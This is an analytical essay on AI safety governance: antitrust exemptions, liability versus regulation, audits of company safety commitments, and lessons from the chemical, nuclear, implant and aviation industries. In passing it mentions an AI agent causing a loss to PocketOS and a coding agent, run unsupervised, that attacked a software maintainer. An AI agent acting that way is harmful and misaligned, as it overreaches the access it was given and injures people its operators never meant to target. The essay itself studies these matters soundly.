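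The companies did not all want the same thing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company could start work without waiting for an exemption. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations.

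*FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson objected to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law with the Department of Justice. He expected the regulation to keep new competitors out and the exemption to let existing companies cooperate. "Everyone should be deeply suspicious about this," he said, adding that this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, similarly objected to letting a few companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

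Safety measures can favor established AI companies. A test that costs $10 million is a minor expense for OpenAI but could ruin a startup, and a joint pause would help whichever companies were already ahead. But these are mainly reasons not to let the companies set their own terms, and a government could impose conditions on a pause.

A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July would protect coordinated delays from antitrust law only if companies notified the Justice Department beforehand and could prove that they had acted in good faith, solely to address certain serious risks. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article whose authors' institute advised on the bill, describes abuse as highly unlikely under these conditions. That seems optimistic, since a delay can reduce a real danger and hurt a competitor at the same time, and a company's motives are hard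 to prove either way.

Official guidance might be easier to get. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Ferguson might agree, since in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, as Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) notes. But guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the one the subscribers brought.

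### How weak regulation can backfire

A law requiring every developer to stop at the same danger threshold would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. It could also impose the same penalty on any developer that didn't stop, which a voluntary promise can't do.

The law could still do harm if it applied to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, 2025) examines this using an economic model in which a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a deployer adapts it for a particular use. Both companies can spend money on safety and performance, and they share the revenue on terms they agreed beforehand.

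A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the deployer can make the final product less safe than it would be without regulation. The developer can spend less on safety because it knows the deployer will have to bring the product up to the minimum. Suitable standards for both companies make the product safer, and can leave both better off because each can rely on the other to do its part.

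This is a good argument against regulating only the businesses that use AI, but it depends on the regulator being able to measure safety and punish anyone who falls short. The model also has only one developer, so it can't show how regulation would affect a race between developers.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

In the 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, economist Steven Shavell set out four factors for choosing between liability and regulation.

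He first considered who knows more about the risks. If companies understand the risks and the cost of precautions better than the government does, liability works better because it lets them choose the precautions. Developers know their own models best. But nobody knows much about the probability of a catastrophe, and a regulator can compare incidents at several companies that don't share them with each other. Governments can also learn more by testing models themselves. A recent US executive order asks developers to voluntarily allow a 30-day government review before release. On balance, differences in knowledge favour liability for everyday precautions but are less decisive for extreme risks.

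If the choice depends on whether the developer could pay for the harm, liability is better suited to a loss like PocketOS's, which Anthropic could easily cover, and regulation is better suited to a pandemic that a model helped someone start, which no developer could pay for.

Regulation also has an advantage for many AI harms because those responsible may never be sued. If a fraudster uses a model to steal $20 from each of a million people, few of them will know that AI was involved, and hardly any will think it worthwhile to sue. Other harms may appear only years later, when the logs are gone. PocketOS was unusual in knowing almost at once which agent had done the damage.

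Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts only deal with cases in which someone has been hurt, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike. Frontier models are a partial exception, because so few companies develop them that supervising every developer would cost a government very little compared with the harm the models might cause. Supervising every business that deploys an AI agent would cost far more. Shavell thought the two methods should often be used together, and his factors suggest regulating developers for the most severe risks and relying mainly on liability for ordinary accidents whose victims can identify the cause.

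## Audits of whether companies keep their safety commitments

Game theory gives reasons to expect companies to break safety promises that carry no penalty. It is hard to find out whether they do, because most of what they promised happens where outsiders cannot see it. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out by scoring companies on what they make public. These studies are audits only in a loose sense, since none of the researchers could inspect a company's records.

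### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The three-page text gives no test for deciding whether a company has done enough, and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments.

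*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each using words from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each one. A company got one point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

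| Commitment | Indicators | Result at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Have people inside and outside the company try to make its models misbehave | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the commitment lists |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 3 | 11 companies scored zero |
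| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 8 companies scored zero |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 14 companies got full marks |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Do research on risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering safety teams |
| Use AI on society's greatest problems | 3 | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |

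OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic got 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%. (The abstracts of different versions of the paper put it at 52%, 53% or 54%, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. This is one of the more important promises, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

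For one indicator, the scorers had to rely heavily on their own judgment. The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of a product, but nobody had defined "empower". Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether each company publicly identified such a team, and whether its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and gave a source and a quotation for each decision. The whole group discussed any disagreements.

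Only Google and Inflection passed. The evidence was that safety checks were part of their pre-launch process and that safety staff could use a full range of tools to block malicious users. OpenAI got no point because the researchers found no document that met their test, but it may still have had a powerful safety team that it had not described.

Some of the high scores are equally hard to interpret. Of the 14 companies with full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, eight made no models of that kind and so had nothing to label. Every company got the point for joining a forum for sharing information because all 16 belonged to the same government consortium, but it isn't clear that members discussed risks there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting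 some abuse.

### Grades for safety and for openness

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute gathered public documents on nine companies and sent each a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade the companies from A to F in six areas. They applied absolute standards, so each grade is meant to describe a company's practices rather than its rank among its rivals.

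| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Four of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade, and only Meta got a higher one. The change at OpenAI is tiny, since its score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, which could lower a company's grade even if its practices hadn't changed. The fall is therefore weak evidence that companies have become less careful. The low grades themselves are more striking, with no company scoring above a D+ for plans to keep very advanced AI under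 control.

The reviewers' specific criticisms are more useful than the letter grades. They found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model could help people cause harm, and almost none had let independent experts check their safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used the model widely before outside testers finished checking it for dangers. The reviewers could find no procedure at xAI that linked the danger thresholds in its framework to decisions about release.

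Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only how much companies disclose about the general-purpose models they build, using 100 indicators on topics such as training data, model size and effects on society. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies scored an average of 41 out of 100, which was 17 points lower than in 2024 but 4 points higher than in 2023. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about their models.

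The 17-point fall overstates how much more secretive the industry has become. The researchers made several indicators harder and added new ones, so a company could disclose as much as before and still lose points. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four were far below the average. Without them, the average would have been about 50.

Some of the decline looks real, though. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Companies were also less willing to help, which doesn't depend on how hard the indicators are. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own transparency fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral prepared reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

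These two indexes are less direct tests of promise-keeping than the White House audit, because they also cover things companies never promised. A company can therefore get a low transparency score without breaking a promise.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

The Seoul signatories had until the February 2025 summit in France to publish their safety frameworks. This promise is among the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published one.

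The Future of Life Institute found that seven of the nine companies in its index had signed the commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published a framework by June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai (called Zhipu when it signed) had not, about 16 months after the deadline. The count is partial because nine of the 16 original signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung, are not in the index.

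Five out of seven is a fairly good result for a promise with no penalty. But publishing a framework was the easiest part of what the companies promised. They also promised to hold back a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own threshold, and there is no comparable count for that. A count would be difficult to produce because outsiders would have to know about models that a company had decided not to build or release.

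### How the frameworks changed

A company can also keep its promise to have a framework while weakening what the framework requires. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it published both the old and new versions of its framework and explained at length why it made the changes.

Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and tied each to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. The company made modest revisions in 2024 and 2025. On 24 February 2026, it adopted version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe version 3.0 as the most significant update so far.

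The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ greatly, as they do for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. The policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that such a model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, which would probably require security good enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

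Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. One was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. Another reason was that governments had done less than it had hoped. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

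The argument about competitors, which describes a prisoner's dilemma, is the most relevant to voluntary promises in general. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused and the others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

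The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic's policy says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The company had also introduced its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at a reasonable cost. It therefore gave up the pledge before the pledge had forced it to pause. In its defence, withdrawing a promise openly is better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it when it applies. Anthropic also says it chose not to define the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them.

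thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Whether it did depends on what it had promised. The company could revise its policy, and had done so before, so the policy was not quite a promise never to change. But a pledge to pause gives little assurance if the company can remove it when a pause begins to look likely, and anyone who had relied on the pledge has good reason to feel misled.

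Anthropic's new policy is less binding than the old one but requires more public disclosure. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in some circumstances. Anthropic also sets public goals for safety work, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress.

The evidence on the other two leading developers comes mainly from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued in April 2025, still calls for development to halt at the highest danger level, but one reviewer objected that it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. That clause suggests a reason close to Anthropic's. The reviewers also criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule its internal safety advisory group.

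Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.1 in April 2026. It now covers more dangers, including manipulation and models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and puts more emphasis on models used inside the company. But one reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided earlier versions' commitments to pause. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators were involved, which may help explain the change.

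The institute's overall verdict is that these three companies and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own.

### Problems with the scores

The companies did not promise the White House that they would publish evidence of their work, except in the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues gave no point when a company disclosed nothing, so a zero can mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. This matters most for the security of model weights, which had the lowest average score, 17%, because describing defences in detail would help attackers. That score is therefore poor evidence that the weights were badly protected.

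The audit's results on model weights are better evidence that the public can't tell whether companies keep their commitments than that companies break them. Each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so useful disclosure was possible, but most companies had disclosed nothing. The researchers reasonably conclude that companies that make public promises should have a duty to report on them.

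Companies lose points for what they don't disclose, and can gain them by publishing a well-written document. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming. Yet *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a 2024 Transformer article, recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The score and the report could both be accurate, since a company can run tests and publish the results without leaving enough time to act on them.

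The same article shows how a company can technically keep a vague promise. Companies had promised to reward outsiders who found flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had programmes for this, but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thought that even a programme with many exclusions arguably complied.

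The Future of Life Institute admits it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful. Employees could correct a false report, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers thought OpenAI's record didn't live up to its policy.

The scorers' judgement also affects the results. In the White House audit, the two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. Two people guessing would have agreed about half the time, since the final scores were split almost evenly between yes and no. The agreement is respectable, but scoring what looks like a simple checklist still involves a lot of judgement. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both that audit and the transparency index, a yearly effort to measure companies' openness (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The two studies also share much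 of their method, so they are not fully independent.

The problem is more serious for the safety index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that its concerns are shared by several prominent panel members. The panel could also weigh the indicators within each area as it liked. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but a company could decline to endorse it for respectable reasons and still be careful with the models it sells.

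Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because their business customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be true of some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. Facts like this are the most reliable part of the index because they don't depend on the panel's opinions.

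No audit shows what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on safety, took the top six places in the White House audit. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while those that joined in September 2023 averaged less than half. The promises may have worked best on the most committed companies, or companies that already did most of these things may have been more willing to sign, as Wang and colleagues think more likely. Every company described what its models could do, but this also helps to advertise them, so companies might have done it without a promise.

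The Seoul results have the same weakness. Five of the seven signatories in the safety index published a framework, and neither of the two companies that hadn't signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did so. But all five belong to American groups, and none of the four companies without a framework does, so the five may have published for reasons other than signing, such as pressure from their staff or the prospect of new state laws. A better study would score companies before and after they signed and compare them with similar companies that never did, but few large developers have signed nothing.

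The best evidence that a safety commitment changed a company's behaviour comes from Anthropic. The company says in a post that its safety policy led it to build filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and that it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the claim is specific, and the company admits in the same post that other parts of the policy failed.

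### In defence of imperfect promises

Seven companies agreed to the White House commitments in July 2023, whereas the EU's AI Office could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. During those three years, the realistic alternative to a weak commitment was often no commitment. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see early versions of possible rules in practice.

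Some of those prototypes seem to have become law. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months, and that the ideas behind these frameworks helped to shape laws in California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice. The wording of California's law gives this some support. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing their danger thresholds and the precautions attached to them, which is very close to what companies promised at Seoul. Legislators might have thought of this without the companies, but they would have had no working examples to copy.

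A promise may also reduce the pressure for a law, which weakens this defence. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. An audit can reveal this only if the promise is clear enough to test. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, fit each company's role, and require regular public reports. Some commitments already fit each company's role. In the 2024 commitments on sexual images, for example, Meta and Microsoft took on different duties that reflected the platforms they run.

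Even with better wording, auditors would still have to rely on what companies choose to publish. A bad grade also has few consequences for a company. The Future of Life Institute hopes its grades will put pressure on companies' reputations, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. But xAI, which had answered the institute's earlier surveys, didn't return the latest one and fell from a D to an F. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said in 2024 that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Such assessments would require access to a company's models and records, and someone with the power to act on the findings.

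## Evidence from other industries

Almost every large AI developer has made safety promises, so older industries offer better comparisons. Some American chemical companies joined a voluntary safety scheme while others stayed out. A 1994 law freed the makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits over older planes. In the early 1990s, a wave of claims hit suppliers of one kind of medical device but not suppliers of other devices. These cases differ from AI in how many companies there are, how fast the product changes, who gets hurt and how bad the worst accident could be, so some are much better guides than others.

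### A voluntary scheme in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

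The codes contain over 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Much of this is also true of the Seoul commitments.

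King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than their peers, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test depends heavily on the few companies that joined or left during the period. None of their tests showed that the programme had helped.

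The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over those ten years. Someone who looked only at the members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited Responsible Care. The same mistake is easy to make with AI companies that sign declarations.

Companies choose whether to join a self-regulation programme, so members may differ from non-members in ways researchers can't observe. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member, although nothing in Louisiana had changed. The method works only if cleaner techniques don't spread from one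 plant to the other.

The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all plants, so membership cancelled out nearly four years of progress. The earlier version measured pollution per employee and found an increase of 7–9%, but only in some tests. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but neither version found that the average member became cleaner.

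King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme could make its members dirtier because membership works as a kind of insurance. If outsiders can't tell careful members from careless ones, a careless company gets some of the credit the others have earned, and after an accident it can show that it was following accepted practice. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and less once Responsible Care existed. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation better than it protected the people living near its plants.

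The results for accidents are much more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was the same. The true effect could be within or outside that range, but both methods found fewer accidents.

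One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, voluntary schemes for AI should, like concern for reputation, protect a developer's customers better than third parties. However, there are so few frontier developers that each can watch the others closely, which is harder for the roughly 180 companies in the chemical association.

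### Certificates and inspectors

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to have an outside auditor certify that they were following it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that the requirement had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

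These findings suggest that auditors alone may not make AI companies keep their promises. Andrew King, who co-wrote the first study of the programme, argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes check compliance impartially and discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Certification gave Responsible Care more impartial checking but added little discipline of this kind.

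Certificates have done better elsewhere. ISO 14001 is an environmental standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, sets out how a company should organise its work but does not limit the harm it may do. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's earlier record and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek a certificate. But regulators already oversaw every facility in the study. ISO/IEC 42001 may achieve less, because no government inspects AI developers nearly as thoroughly and because an AI product can change several times between audits.

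In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that had committed to policing themselves actually did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to do so.

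So promises seem to work better when backed by inspections, but can't replace them. The result about bad records is a problem for AI policy, because the developers whose promises the public most needs to rely on are probably the least likely to keep them. A government would have only a few frontier developers to watch, which helps.

Other voluntary pollution programmes have had mixed results, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite credible studies on both sides. Responsible Care is a warning about one design, in which companies set their own targets and lose little by missing them, and AI companies have mostly chosen that design.

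### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident anywhere would lead the government to close every plant. One chief executive told the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

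INPO sends teams to each plant, including experienced staff from rival companies, and they assess everything from the equipment to the managers. INPO then grades the plant and briefs the chief executive of the company in front of its management. Once a year it gathers the chief executives and shows them everyone's grades, starting with the best, a practice one of them called "management by embarrassment".

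When shame fails, INPO applies more pressure, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It found that managers there were not enforcing standards, and a year later it found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the owner's chief executive and then met him privately, but the next inspection still went badly. INPO finally convened an industry panel, whose report was so harsh that the owner's board pushed the company's top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out the reforms.

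A bad grade from INPO also has consequences. According to INPO's account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, its evaluations affect what members pay for insurance, and it can suspend a member. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, it makes sure that the Commission, which can shut down a plant, finds out. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessments to the Commission, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown.

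| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | Visiting inspectors, including staff from other operators |
| What members learn about each other | Whatever comes up at meetings | Every plant's grade |
| What a poor performer faces | Offers of help | Pressure on its board, dearer insurance, possible suspension |
| Who stands behind the scheme | No regulator enforces the codes | A regulator that can close the plant |
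| How members compete | Openly, for the same customers | Mostly little, because regulators set many of their prices |

American nuclear plants improved a great deal. In the early 1970s they produced less than half the electricity they could have generated by running at full power all year. That share rose to almost 91% by 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them, and the country has had no major nuclear accident since.

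But every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. Taylor and Wolak list several other causes that may have helped: the Commission tightened its own oversight, the number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping their reactors running. INPO probably helped too, but nobody has shown how much.

INPO's members also had unusually good financial reasons to cooperate. A reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown, and *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive as saying that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Safety was therefore often profitable, which is less often the case in AI.

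The threat of an industry-wide shutdown, which held INPO together, may also be weaker in AI. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power, which a country can replace with other sources of electricity, with banking, which governments consider too important to close. Banks had many regulators before the 2008 financial crisis but no equivalent of INPO, and they took enormous risks. AI now looks more like banking because more than a billion people use it and investment in it supports economic growth. Developers may therefore reasonably doubt that a government would shut down the whole industry because one company was careless.

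An inspection body for AI would also need to establish its authority faster than INPO did, because AI models change faster than reactors. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which it gained more authority.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant reports confidential so that its inspectors can be candid. It used to circulate the reports throughout the industry, and inspectors softened their language because chief executives worried about what the reports might reveal. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner. A similar body for AI might find more problems than any outside audit, but the public would be unable to check its findings. The body would also need protection from antitrust law.

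Even in nuclear power, newcomers are putting the arrangement under strain. Camacho found that only one of nine start-ups in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. The Commission's chairman has justified plans for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. This is risky because INPO's authority depends partly on having the Commission behind it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, and the commission's co-chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that the body would supplement strong federal regulation.

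### What liability does to innovation

AI developers often warn that liability would slow innovation. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested this by comparing American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. At low and moderate costs, companies with higher liability costs did more research and introduced more new products. For the average company, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high costs, liability discouraged innovation.

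A possible explanation is that companies respond to lawsuits by designing safer products, until liability costs grow so large that they abandon the product. The study compares different companies rather than the same ones before and after a change in the law, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. For AI, the result suggests that liability for ordinary accidents could encourage useful safety research. It is much weaker evidence that liability for catastrophes would do the same, because the potential damages are far beyond anything an ordinary manufacturer faced.

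A case from medicine shows that the risk of lawsuits can drive suppliers out of a market. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants containing a few cents' worth of Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont instead. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants soon followed. DuPont and other large suppliers decided that the implant market was too small to be worth the risk, and stopped selling materials to implant makers.

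*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, which didn't depend on the same suppliers. Patenting of implants fell by about 36% relative to the other devices. The suppliers' own patenting of new materials hardly changed, so their customers lost the most. In 1998, Congress passed a law to protect such suppliers.

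A developer that supplies a model to thousands of businesses is in some ways like DuPont. If a small medical start-up builds a product on the model, injures patients and goes bankrupt, the patients will look for someone richer to sue. The developer might then refuse to sell to any medical company. This is a good reason to be careful with joint and several liability.

The comparison has limits, though. DuPont earned almost nothing from implants and could abandon them with little loss, whereas selling to other businesses is a large part of AI developers' business. Teflon was also a passive material that Vitek chose to put in a jaw, while an AI model may itself take the action that hurts someone, and its developer can often correct the fault. Patent counts also don't measure safety, so the absence of some of the missing implants may have done little harm.

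### When makers stop paying, do users take more care?

Liability can also change how carefully people use a product. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 protects makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits once a plane is 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2012) compares accidents among planes younger and older than that cut-off.

The end of the makers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Owners seem to have become more careful because they or their families would now bear more of the cost of a crash. For example, they flew less often at night and filed flight plans more often. Some retired their oldest planes.

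This is evidence that making developers pay for everything could make users careless. Someone who expects compensation may give an agent access to files it doesn't need, or approve its actions without reading them. But a careless pilot risks being hurt in a crash, while the operator of the coding agent that attacked a software maintainer risked very little by letting it run unsupervised. Protecting the developer from the maintainer's claim would have given that operator no new reason to be careful. The aircraft study therefore supports limiting what careless users can recover for their own losses, but gives almost no support for limiting claims by third parties.

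The aviation evidence also leaves out how removing liability affects manufacturers' safety decisions. The manufacturer of an 18-year-old plane settled its design long ago, so removing liability at that age can hardly make the design worse. AI developers are still updating the models that people use, and a developer that no longer expected to pay for accidents could cut its safety spending within weeks. Users might take more care, but total harm could still rise.

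### A cap on liability for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main American example of a liability rule written for catastrophes. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and they were reluctant to do so if one accident could ruin them. It also wanted to be sure that victims would receive something. The current version, which runs until 2065, pays for an accident in stages:

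- The operator's insurance pays the first $500 million. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.
- If that runs out, the owners of all 95 large reactors in the country pay up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5%. This brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
- Beyond that, nobody in the industry owes anything more, and Congress decides whether to help.

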